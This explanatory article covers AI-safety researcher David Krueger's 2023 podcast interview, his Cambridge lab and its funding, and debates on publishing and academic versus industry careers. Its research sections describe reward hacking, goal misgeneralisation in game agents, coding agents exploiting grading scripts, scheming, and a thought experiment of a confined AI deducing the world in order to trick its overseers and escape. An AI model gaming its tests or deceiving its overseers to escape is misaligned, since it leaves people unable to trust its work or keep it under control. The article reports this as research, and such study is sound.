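# David Krueger on The Inside View: doing research on extinction risk from AI as a machine-learning professor

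## What was the interview, and what kind of research group did Krueger run?

David Krueger is a machine-learning researcher who works on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose its prospects. In January 2023 he was an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, where he led a group working on the safety of deep learning. Deep learning is the method behind nearly all current AI, in which engineers train large neural networks on data instead of writing rules. That month the podcaster Michaël Trazzi published a long interview with Krueger. They talked about how he had built a university group, why machine-learning academics and the people most worried about extinction misunderstand each other, and why he did not expect technical research alone to remove the danger.

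The 2-hour-45-minute episode came out on 7 January 2023 on Trazzi's podcast *The Inside View*, about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Trazzi posted excerpts the same day as *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (2023) on LessWrong, a website where researchers publish and debate much alignment work outside academic journals. He had started the podcast so guests could explain their "inside views" of existential risk, meaning predictions based on the details of the problem rather than on how similar cases turned out. Krueger's episode is one of three that Trazzi recommends to people interested in alignment research. When he shared it on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, he thought it offered advice on how to explain alignment to machine-learning researchers and fund the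 work, and insight into how academics see it. The excerpts also discuss the more speculative question of how much an AI system could work out about the outside world from a very limited stream of data.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard because engineers train a neural network rather than writing a goal into it. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise a score, and the engineers find out afterwards how the system behaves. The score may be a poor stand-in for what they wanted, and the system may behave differently in situations that training did not include. On his University of Cambridge page, Krueger used "x-risk", short for existential risk, to mean human extinction resulting from out-of-control AI systems, the worst outcome of such failures. People in the field also often discuss timelines, their estimates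 of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds people at most work. Timelines matter to a professor because a doctoral student who starts today will not finish for three or four years.

Krueger earned a mathematics degree at Reed College in Oregon, then spent 2013 to 2021 in Montreal, doing his master's and doctorate at Mila, the deep-learning institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. He said on the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* page that he went into AI because he was already worried about its effects on society, particularly existential risk. Many safety researchers instead started with an interest in the technology. In 2018 he was an intern on the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI company. By the time Cambridge hired him, he had also helped run an informal safety meeting alongside NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, and co-written three research agendas, according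 to Adam Gleave's assessment of him in the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021).

The Cambridge post was tenure-track, which means that the university employs a researcher for a trial period of some years and then decides whether to make the job permanent. A professor in this position chooses their own research topics, picks students from those who apply, supervises them, and decides how to spend any grants. The university still sets the fees and the admissions calendar, expects the professor to teach, and may own very little computing equipment, so a new professor can have plenty of freedom to choose research but almost no resources to carry it out.

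### A group without an agenda

Krueger ran his group without an "agenda", which in alignment research usually means an account of what would make advanced AI safe, together with the problems someone would have to solve to get there. A group with an agenda recruits people to work on those problems. Trazzi introduced Krueger as someone with no agenda as such, who tried to enable seven PhD students to drive their own research. Krueger told him that he found the word "very grandiose", and that machine-learning people at his level or above would more often say they were pursuing a few research directions. He had co-written three agendas himself, all before the group existed. When he began hiring, he looked for talented people who knew machine learning, understood the problem and cared about it, and whom he would like to have around. He then planned to "put them all together and just see what happens."

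Krueger's students could start from his own research interests, which were related. He listed four in his statement for the Future of Life Institute. He wanted to know whether foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots, would develop goals of their own even though their training did not obviously call for any. He wanted to understand generalisation, which is how a network applies what it has learned to unfamiliar situations. He worked on reward modelling, in which researchers train one network to predict human preferences and then use its predictions as the score for training another. And he wanted to control instrumental goals, intermediate aims that a system picks up because they help it achieve its main one, as when a recommender system learns to manipulate its users. Krueger thought reward modelling was among the most promising short-term approaches, but only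 if the reward model generalised well. It would also still rely on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to increase a score), which raises the worry about instrumental goals again. Students who chose freely among these topics were quite likely to work on problems close to a colleague's.

Krueger had largely explained why he would not choose one problem for the whole group two years before the interview, in his essay *AI x-risk reduction* (2021). He accepted there that some researchers should concentrate on their own technical work if they had a clear agenda, a model of how it would substantially reduce existential risk, and a well-examined belief that their own contribution would make a large difference to it. He did not think he met these conditions. All the technical research he could imagine doing seemed likely to have a fairly marginal effect, whereas he liked managing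 people and had far more ideas than he could follow up alone. A loose group makes sense given those beliefs. If no single line of work looks likely to be decisive, committing seven people to one achieves very little, and most of the group's value has to come from the researchers it trains.

Somebody who does have a promising idea should probably do the opposite. The Long-Term Future Fund backed one such researcher, John Wentworth, in the same round as Krueger. Wentworth worked alone and wanted $35,000 to test one empirical claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Four of the fund's six managers gave his application the highest possible score. Work of this kind builds on itself, and an outsider can check after a year whether the claim has held up. A group organised around such a claim also gives a new student a well-prepared problem on the first day and colleagues who know it thoroughly.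 Such research may even be the better way to make a field grow. In a reply to *AI x-risk reduction*, the writer of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, expected more growth from good research that opens up new problems than from direct mentoring, partly because students can get mentoring from ordinary PhD programmes.

But an agenda-led group needs its idea to be right, or at least fruitful. If the idea fails, it fails for everyone at once, and the leader may be slow to hear about it, having hired people who found the idea convincing. In 2021, no approach to alignment had a record nearly strong enough to make this a comfortable bet. Seven separate projects spread the risk and give students practice at choosing problems, which they will need when they run their own groups. Jesse Hoogland, a research assistant in Krueger's lab, went on Trazzi's podcast in July 2023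 to discuss developmental interpretability (the study of how structure forms inside a network as it trains), which was not on Krueger's list of subjects.

The loose arrangement also has drawbacks. One supervisor has to keep up with seven literatures, and seven unconnected results may never combine into a larger one. Beginners can also choose poor topics. Gleave raised this concern about a different student in the same round of grants, whose research direction was still tentative. The student might settle on topics with no bearing on the long-term future, and research directions tend to persist.

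Krueger's safeguard was to hire people who "really seem to understand and care" about the problem. A professor can leave the choice of topic to such people with some confidence. This seems a reasonable substitute for a plan, but it will tend to select people who don't need to be drawn into the field, which conflicts with one of the hopes people had for the group. Gleave thought the largest benefit of a new academic lab, though also one of the least certain, would be to attract students with some interest in safety but little previous exposure to it, because so many people already in the field had come to it through effective altruism.

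### Who paid for it

Krueger had to raise money quickly because Cambridge had made its offer after many of the deadlines for student funding had passed. His first applicants were too late for most scholarships, and few were open to students from abroad in any case. Three funders concerned with existential risk funded the group in the first half of 2021, when it barely existed.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that takes applications from individuals and small projects, granted up to $200,000 for students and computing. It is the only one of the three to have published its reasoning at length. By Gleave's count, only one academic lab in the world, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, had a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety, and he wanted many more. Students who cared about safety often ended up in labs that worked on something else. He had advised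 prospective students to put the quality of a programme ahead of the chance to work on what they thought important, and he hoped that labs like Krueger's would make the choice unnecessary. He estimated that graduates of a safety lab would save six months to a year of reading and sorting out their thinking after the doctorate. The location mattered because he thought most of the best academic AI research happens at about twenty universities. He considered Cambridge good enough, although Stanford or MIT would have excited him more.

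Gleave was concerned that the money came without restrictions, so Krueger could spend it on a student the fund would never have chosen. He accepted this because Krueger needed to make quick offers to people with deadlines elsewhere, and because a new professor has a strong incentive to recruit well. He also worried that experienced supervisors might soon stop being scarce, which would make one more lab less valuable. He still judged that the grant "(barely)" cleared the bar for funding on its short-term effects alone.

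Much of the case rested on a shortage of hardware. Researchers train neural networks on chips called GPUs, and the Cambridge laboratory that Krueger was joining had around two per student, spread across small servers and workstations. A student there told Gleave that the shortage limited which experiments people could attempt and wasted their time. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger* page, which the same grantmaking team wrote later, gives a figure of fewer than two GPUs per member for Krueger's own group, none of them state of the art. Students could choose their own projects, but the hardware limited them to small ones. Krueger seems to have minded this less than most people would. When a commenter on his essay asked about subfields where good research takes a lot of computing, he suggested partnering with companies or pushing for government money. He added that he was more optimistic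 than most about toy problems, which are scaled-down versions of a question that run on modest equipment.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $250,000 over four years for Krueger's machine-learning research. The only reason it published for the grant was that the work fell within its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. A year later, it named him among the academics who shared a round of about $16.6 million for alignment work on deep learning, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, which does not give each recipient's amount.

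The largest sum by far was $1,000,000 from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists it as general support for the group. In the fund's unusual procedure, six recommenders each estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and revise their estimates as they discuss them. The donors specify how far they want to defer to each recommender, software simulates many ways of delegating the money, and the donors can then make final adjustments. The system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable, and any one recommender can veto an endorsement. Krueger's grant was the fourth-largest of the round, about seven times what Tallinn gave in the same round to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential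 Risk. The recommenders gave no reasons for individual grants. Their assessment was not fully independent of the Long-Term Future Fund's, because Oliver Habryka was both a recommender here and a manager of that fund.

The two funds had also agreed to share the cost, so the first $120,000 that Krueger received through the Survival and Flourishing Fund would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund. If the repayment came out of the million, the three grants left him with $1.33 million. That is a lot for a new professor, but doctoral students can be expensive. In the same round the Long-Term Future Fund set aside $250,000 for one student from outside Britain to do a doctorate, and seven at that price would come to $1.75 million, not including GPUs. Students with British fees or outside scholarships cost a professor much less, and some of Krueger's had their own funding. Lauro Langosco, one of his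 doctoral students, held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, which also gave £5,000 to Usman Anwar for research in collaboration with Krueger.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund credits its grant with supporting publications "widely regarded as pioneering". This is weak evidence that the money was well spent, because it comes from the team that made the grant, and the papers themselves are a better guide.

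### A second way in

By 2024 the group, now called the Krueger AI Safety Lab, was taking on interns for shorter stays as well as doctoral students. The lab's *Krueger Lab AI Safety Internship 2024* (2024) offered paid research placements in technical safety and in governance, with the option to work remotely. Applicants had until 29 January to complete a form of short essay questions. The lab expected the form to take an hour and planned to judge the answers on content. It then interviewed the applicants it shortlisted.

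The group relied heavily on picking the right people, and internships were useful for this because a few months of work together reveals more about a person than an application does. Internships also reached people at other universities who were still deciding what to work on. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists Joschka Braun as an intern in the lab. He was a master's student at Tübingen in Germany and had worked on controlling the text that language models generate. In Krueger's lab he studied representation engineering, in which researchers try to change a model's behaviour by directly altering its internal activity. ERA ran an eight-week paid summer programme in Cambridge in 2024, with the Krueger lab as one of its partners.

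## How can worries about extinction become research that machine-learning academics accept?

Krueger told Trazzi that machine-learning researchers and the existential safety community, his name for the people who work to reduce existential risk from AI, do not understand or appreciate each other's perspective. He wanted to fix this partly because he expected to need academics' support for holding back dangerous systems. The misunderstanding also gets in the way of research. Many arguments for extinction risk concern systems that nobody has built, while machine-learning academics usually judge a claim by a proof or an experiment. Two people with opposite intuitions about a future system have little to discuss if neither can offer a proof or an experiment, so Krueger's remedy was to test the intuitions.

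His example was a story he associated with LessWrong. Engineers confine a superintelligent system so that its only contact with the world is text, perhaps a single yes-or-no question a day. The system notices floating-point errors, the tiny rounding mistakes in its own hardware's arithmetic. It somehow uses them to reconstruct the entire outside world and plan how to trick everybody and get out. The story assumes that the system is arbitrarily smart, and Krueger said a lot of people object to that assumption. He was also unsure how many people really believed anything this extreme.

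His own intuition went the other way, but he thought the important question was at what point a system could reverse engineer the world from so little data, or at least narrow it down to a set of possible worlds that includes the real one. An observation with two possible outcomes can at best halve a list of equally likely candidates, so 20 observations could pick out one world from about a million. But a million is a very short list of possible worlds, and the real one has to be on it. Greater intelligence would help a system draw up a better list and learn more from each observation, but it cannot replace data the system never receives. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much information leaks through to the system and how good its initial guesses are, and an experimenter could vary both.

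Krueger also described a danger that requires much less than arbitrary intelligence. A system might have many concepts and many possible models of how the world works, but lack the data to tell which model is right. He imagined a household robot that has never been outside the house. It might decide to explore, or somebody might let it out by mistake or on purpose. It would then start collecting the missing data and could become much more intelligent very quickly. Anyone who had tested only what the robot knew indoors would have had little warning. The example fits chatbots poorly, since they learn from a large share of the public internet before anyone uses them, but it could apply to a system that has only done one narrow job.

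By the time of the interview, Krueger had co-written two papers that studied other worries from the existential safety community in this way, one using a theorem and the other mostly using video games.

### A robot that cleans only the attic

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what the designers wanted. Researchers had collected many examples, such as a boat in a racing game that went round in circles picking up bonus points instead of finishing the course. But they had no definition precise enough to prove things about. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) supplied the first such definition. Krueger and Joar Skalse, who was then at Oxford, contributed equally to the paper.

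The definition uses three ideas from reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and it may involve chance. A reward function assigns points to actions. The expected return of a policy, written J(π), is the total number of points it earns on average, with later points usually counting for less. Now take two reward functions, such as the true one and a proxy that engineers use in its place. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

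J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is hackable if some available change of policy raises the expected return on one and lowers it on the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower it on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues deliberately left out of the definition how likely training is to make the harmful change, because reinforcement learning is unpredictable and better training sometimes produces sudden, qualitatively new behaviour.

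They illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at one point, but the proxy gives a point only for the attic. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic raises its proxy score from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1, so this pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy also gives a point for the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the pair is unhackable, even though the proxy leaves out the kitchen.

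Small differences in value can matter too. Suppose the kitchen is really worth 2 points and the other two rooms 1 and 1.5, while the proxy counts each room as 1. This proxy is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth 3 points and the other two rooms total 2.5. Roughly, a proxy can leave out details if together they matter less than any one detail it includes.

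The main theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and any set of policies that contains an "open set", meaning that it includes at least one policy along with all slight variations of it. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same return, then they rank all the policies identically. So a useful proxy is safe from hacking only if it already ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does.

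The proof relies on expected return being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. In an open set, one can adjust these frequencies slightly in any direction the environment permits. Each reward function has a direction in which its return increases fastest, and unless the two directions coincide, some small adjustment will raise one return and lower the other.

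The cleaning robot shows this as well. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom was safe only because the robot had so few options. If the robot can also clean rooms with some probability, it can switch from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, and only half the time. Its expected proxy reward then rises from 0 to 0.5, while its expected true reward drops from 1 to 0.5.

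The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that already do well, or only policies that hardly ever act at random, because both sets contain open sets. However, Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof doesn't make such a proxy easy to find. For infinite sets that contain no open set, the paper gives one example where such a proxy exists and one where it doesn't, but no general answer.

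The definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only problem is some elaborate behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so nobody needs to worry that the dishwashing score would discourage it from doing so. A hackable pair also may not lead to hacking. In an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues, which the paper cites, training on deliberately imperfect proxies produced reward hacking in five of nine settings.

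The paper nevertheless concludes that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Their hackability follows from the theorem, since a learned reward will hardly ever match the true one exactly. But the claim that they can't be safely optimized goes further than the theorem, which doesn't establish how often or how badly things go wrong. The conclusion mattered to Krueger because he considered reward modelling one of the better short-term approaches. The paper recommends using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

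An academic can accept all of this without having an opinion about extinction. The paper mentions the argument that even slightly wrong rewards could be catastrophic, because systems pursuing them would seek power, but adds that nobody has rigorously established it. The theorem makes one step of that argument academically respectable but does not strengthen the most alarming step.

### The moved coin

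Reward hacking arises because the reward is wrong. The existential safety community also worried that a system might learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this, and appeared at a major machine-learning conference the following year. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. It may be more dangerous than ordinary failure, in which the system stops doing anything sensible, because a capable system can do more damage.

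The best-known test uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only way to score. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on newly generated levels that always had the coin at the far right, then put the coin in random places. The network still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same points as getting the coin during training, and the network had learned to go right.

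The learned goal could have been to go right or to reach the wall at the end. The training method had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The researchers then made the wall permeable. All 114 times the character reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

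Other games produced different mistakes. A network that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. A network trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. In the last game, the network collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned points. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

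Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved behaviour in CoinRun. When researchers repeated the test in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. The maze required more variation, because the network kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. In *CoinRun* (2023), a different kind of agent trained only with coins on the right, then learned to go for the coin as it continued training in the altered levels without any reward information.

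These fixes are encouraging, but in most of them somebody already knew which two goals the training had failed to separate. This is easy to see with a coin and a wall, but a system that does most of what an office worker does will have met thousands of cases in training where two goals coincide, and its engineers cannot separate them all. Experiments on arcade games can't show whether this happens in dangerous ways, and the paper does not claim that its networks were planning anything internally.

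The paper's history shows one way a worry can become a research topic. The paper traces public discussion of related ideas to 2016, outside academia. Matthew Barnett proposed the game with keys and chests in 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, and the cheese came from an idea of Evan Hubinger's. The AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to the field, brought the authors together. Krueger joined after they had posted a first version. He proposed a formal definition, suggested the experiment that varied the area where the cheese appeared, and did much of the writing.

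Under the definition he proposed, a system's goal has misgeneralised if its behaviour is easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal than as the output of a fixed rule with no goal, yet it earns little reward. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that a policy heading for the old location of its target was goal-directed, and about 7% for a policy that had only memorised a route and got lost. The calculation soon becomes impossible for large systems. Its main use was to show sceptical readers that there is a real difference between losing competence and keeping it but using it for the wrong purpose.

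Researchers now study reward hacking in language models that write software, where the proxy is often a grading script that checks whether the code passes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) treats hacking as something that one coding agent can pass to another. Its researchers vary what they tell a model about hacking during training. In one prompt, they ask the model to hack whenever it can, because this will help people find faults in the tests. In another, they tell it that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such egregious hacks. A neutral prompt describes the hacks as things language models have done in training. Another prompt makes passing the script the model's only goal. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, this turns the proxy into the true reward, so exploiting the script no longer goes against the instructions.

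People still use the definition too, though more loosely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites it and separates cases where the scoring rule is faulty from cases where the system exploits a bug in its environment. Engineers can use this distinction to decide whether to change the scoring rule or repair the environment, although many cases involve both problems.

### The dispute over publishing

Krueger thought that much more of the existential safety community's work should go through this process. In 2023 he wrote a LessWrong post about people outside both universities and AI companies whom he had urged to publish in machine-learning venues. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 article, lists the three reasons they gave him for not doing so: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were all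 too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger had presented these reasons as a stylised version of a few conversations.

He replied that strangers might have valuable expertise, and that machine-learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety as AI improved. People who couldn't write papers could learn, or hire someone who could. He even suggested that funders make their money conditional on work that outsiders can read and assess. More cynically, he observed that leaving research unpublished protects the people already in the area, because newcomers have to approach them and nobody with more experience comes along to show that the work is wrong or out of date.

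Several commenters thought this last point was unfair. They argued that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, and that there are simpler explanations for not publishing. Publishing might not be worth the time, or people might exaggerate the effort because formatting papers and answering reviewers is boring. Krueger answered that he was talking about the effects of not publishing and the incentives it creates, and was not accusing anyone of bad motives. Another commenter disliked tying money to readable results. The commenter said thousands of people already worked under that condition and asked what a dozen more would change.

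The most substantial objection came from a commenter who does alignment research drawing on neuroscience and had published no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years of full-time work. The commenter thought that aiming for a conference could halve the useful work some people do, or worse if it changed what they chose to study, and that good ideas would reach the field anyway through people like Krueger. The commenter emailed neuroscientists and wrote posts for them in their vocabulary, and believed that far more of them knew the work than would have read a paper.

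That is a good argument for somebody who does all this, but another commenter pointed out that most people don't. Publication also mainly benefits other people, so a researcher who weighs only the personal benefits and drawbacks will publish too little. And researchers can easily believe they are making progress on work that a reviewer would quickly recognise as a repetition of something older. Estimates of the time publication takes vary a lot. In another discussion, one researcher estimated that turning a rough write-up into a peer-reviewed paper takes 10 to 20% of a project's time, far below a half.

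Other commenters disagreed about whether academic publishing is the better system. One, who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, thought other fields should copy the forums, because experts discuss journal articles in private, whereas comments on a post are public and arrive within days. This commenter considered mathematical rigour a separate matter and thought a forum could label its rigorous posts. Another commenter had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning, who often could not judge them at all because the articles had too little connection to code or mathematics. Someone working in mainstream machine learning also found the posts harder to understand than papers. Public comments are a weak substitute for peer review if the machine-learning researchers best placed to object can't follow the argument.

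The history of goal misgeneralisation suggests that the forums and the conferences are good at different things. A reviewer in 2016 would probably have rejected the idea as speculation, but it was worth writing down. It still took an experiment to show that the failure occurs, and Krueger's formal definition came only when the authors were preparing the work for an academic audience. If all funding had depended on publishable results, the people who first had the idea would have struggled to get any.

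The Transformer article gives more weight to the dangers of a closed community. Krueger told the magazine that, until recently, most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger had written on LessWrong that people there make unsupported claims, for example that AIs will be rational agents. He wrote that such claims lead some established researchers to place the site's users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and are very confident.

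Isolation from mainstream academia can also harm the research itself. Researchers who study language complained to the magazine Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute, keep reinventing existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream venues. The article also cites a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with experiments on ape language from 50 years ago. The paper treats scheming as a serious issue but raises the concern that a small group of overlapping authors who already expect dangerous AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also pays for much of the research that the article criticises and has supported Krueger's group.

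Speed is the best reason for staying outside. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in machine learning is also in poor condition, so a safety researcher who accepts the delay can't count on a careful reading. Reviewing is unpaid and difficult, and enough academics had used ChatGPT to do it for them that ICML, the conference that published the coin experiment, added a statement condemning the practice.

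Most machine-learning researchers already get round this by posting preprints, which are finished papers made public before review. Krueger's critics and supporters largely agreed on this approach. The neuroscience-minded commenter thought a preprint was sometimes a great choice, since it has the form of a paper and takes much less time than peer review, and the main opponent in that exchange also recommended starting there. A preprint still takes some work, because moderators of the largest preprint server have rejected hastily converted forum posts. One commenter who successfully adapted two pieces of alignment work had to rewrite and expand both substantially.

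## Is a safety researcher more useful at a university or at an AI company?

In March 2021, after Cambridge had offered him a job, Krueger explained in *AI x-risk reduction* how he had decided between a university and a company. Many people working on existential risk thought he would do more good at a company. Companies have more resources and give researchers fewer duties besides research. People also expected a company to build the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), and an employee might influence how the company built and released it.

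Krueger thought these were good reasons but "far from definitive". He also noticed that people who believed them didn't act on them consistently. Nobody seemed to be going to work at Google itself, though it was bigger than its subsidiary DeepMind and arguably the most likely to build AGI. He asked anyone set on working at a company to consider Google, or a Chinese company.

Krueger preferred a university partly because he didn't like coding much, wasn't a theorist, and didn't want a boss. He also thought a professor was in a better position to speak out. A tenure-track post at a leading university has more status than a research job at a company, and some academics regard employees of big technology companies as sell-outs. No company had convinced him that it was committed to reducing existential risk. He expected companies to discourage outspoken advocacy and oppose any regulation that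 threatened their core business. But he thought radical regulation was probably necessary, along with political activism in alliance with critics of big tech. Tenure would protect him if he said so, although he first had to get through the trial period.

The *Alignment Newsletter* writer disagreed with much of the essay and doubted that anyone could yet know whether radical measures were necessary, but found the argument about speaking out the most persuasive part. That argument also fits what Krueger later told Trazzi, that the "die hard people" who were already convinced could not solve the problem by themselves. Someone who believes that needs to persuade people who are not yet convinced, and those people have reason to discount what an employee says about an employer.

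### Ten researchers or three

Krueger's first argument for the university was that professors produce more new researchers. He made a quick estimate that a professor can produce about 10 in five years and a company researcher about 3. Because these people can train others, he expected the gap to widen exponentially.

How much it widens depends on how many trainees become trainers. Suppose each trainer produces r new researchers in five years, and a fraction f of the first group then trains others at the same rate. After ten years the total is 2r + fr². For example, a professor who trains 10 people every five years trains 20 in ten years. If all of the first 10 become trainers, they train another 100, for a total of 120.

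| Trainees who go on to train others | Starting with a professor | Starting with a company researcher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 15 | 8 |
| One in ten | 30 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| None | 20 | 6 | 3.3 |

The top row is unrealistic. Graduates usually need more experience before they can run a group, and there are far too few professorships for all of them. Many will go to companies instead. If all of the professor's first 10 trainees went to companies and trained 3 people each, the total would be 50, still more than three times the company researcher's 15. The professor's total is higher under all of these assumptions, but mostly because Krueger started with 10 and 3, and he gave no data for either number. His own group had seven doctoral students by January 2023, so 10 in five years was a reasonable guess for a professor with enough money.

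Krueger was comparing numbers of researchers, but three who learned to work on the most advanced models might achieve more than ten who did not. Some trainees would also have entered the field anyway. If all three of the company's trainees would not have, the professor would need the same to be true of more than three of the ten to add more researchers than the company. That isn't much to require, although Krueger's way of hiring favoured people who would probably have entered the field another way.

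The supply of such people has grown quickly. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners in alignment research with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and by 2025 its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. With so many people wanting to join, the field lacks supervisors, so a professor who supervises ten students adds places even if each student is easy to replace. But researchers don't need a professorship to add places. MATS lists Krueger as a mentor, and a company researcher who mentors in a programme like this could train more than three people in five years.

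The *Alignment Newsletter*'s writer expected good research to grow the field more than mentoring would. The writer was thinking partly of their own attempts to clarify the whole field's concepts, and accepted that this might not apply to Krueger. Krueger replied that people should ask where most of their influence will come from. He thought that for most people it could easily come from others, through students or by winning over researchers and decision-makers, and that too few people were trying this. The writer also pointed out that company salaries, which Krueger had basically ignored, let people donate much more.

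Another commenter objected that the two careers are not equally available, because a tenure-track job at a top-20 university is extremely hard to get. Krueger already had his offer, so the objection didn't affect his decision, but it matters for anyone taking his advice. Someone replied that a candidate can try for a professorship and, if that fails, take a research job at a company, and will have lost perhaps two years to postdoctoral work. Krueger had been prepared to move anywhere in the world and would have accepted a university well outside the top 20. He would definitely have reconsidered only if no university in the top 100 had wanted him.

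### How much a delay costs

Krueger thought the disagreement depended mainly on timelines. A professor's influence builds slowly, and if AGI arrives soon, their students may graduate too late to help. He wrote that the university "starts to look like a clear win within 5-10 years", so people would have to be quite confident in very short timelines to prefer a company. He confirmed in the comments that this assumed starting a tenure-track job straight away. For somebody beginning a doctorate, it would be more like 10 to 15 years. Counting from 2021, that means 2026 to 2031 for the new professor and 2031 to 2036 for the doctoral student.

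He had a second reason for planning on longer timelines, which he developed in September 2022 after a year in the job. He thought people were wrong to prepare only for the timelines they considered most likely, and that they should also ask how much their work would help in each case and how many others were already doing it. Perhaps "we are just screwed" if AGI comes soon, in which case effort is better spent preparing for it to come later. And because so many people were making this mistake, work aimed at short timelines might be less neglected than it looked.

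A commenter thought neglect supported the opposite conclusion. If the field kept growing at its current pace, a world with 20 years left might see almost a thousand times as much total work on the problem as a world with five. That assumes a lot, since it requires growth of more than 50% a year for two decades, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. Suppose nobody knows how much work alignment needs, so that 10 to 100 researcher-years is as likely as 100 to 1,000. Each tenfold increase in work then adds the same amount to the chance of success, and one extra researcher matters a tenth as much in a field that has done ten times the work. The commenter estimated that each decade of delay divides the value of a contribution by 20 because more people are working on the problem, and multiplies it by 2 because progress is easier, which leaves it a tenth as valuable. Another commenter,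 who had been about to raise the same objection, would have guessed a factor of 3 to 5 but did not consider 10 crazy.

These figures considerably weaken the mentoring argument. At a factor of 10 per decade, ten trainees who start contributing in ten years are worth one researcher working today. At a factor of 3, they are worth about three. If a professor's students instead start contributing five years later than a company's trainees, the factor of 10 per decade becomes about 3.2, which cancels nearly all of the professor's 10-to-3 advantage. A factor of 3 per decade would still leave the professor almost twice as productive. The actual delay is shorter than five years because doctoral students publish research while they train.

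The commenter accepted that very effective field-building could outweigh the loss, and this is what Krueger was proposing. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes a similar point in his favour, that longer timelines give people more time to increase their resources, including trained researchers, before the critical period. The commenter also conceded that the calculation changes if the chance of success is far below 1% to begin with. Krueger came close to saying the chance was that low under short timelines, so they disagreed largely about whether there would be any hope if AGI came early.

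Krueger has since told the podcast For Humanity that there are less than five years left to change course. Anyone who accepts both that estimate and his figure of 5 to 10 years should probably not start a professorship now in order to train people, and certainly should not start a doctorate for that purpose. Krueger is on leave from his university in 2026 and isn't taking new students.

### When AI does the research

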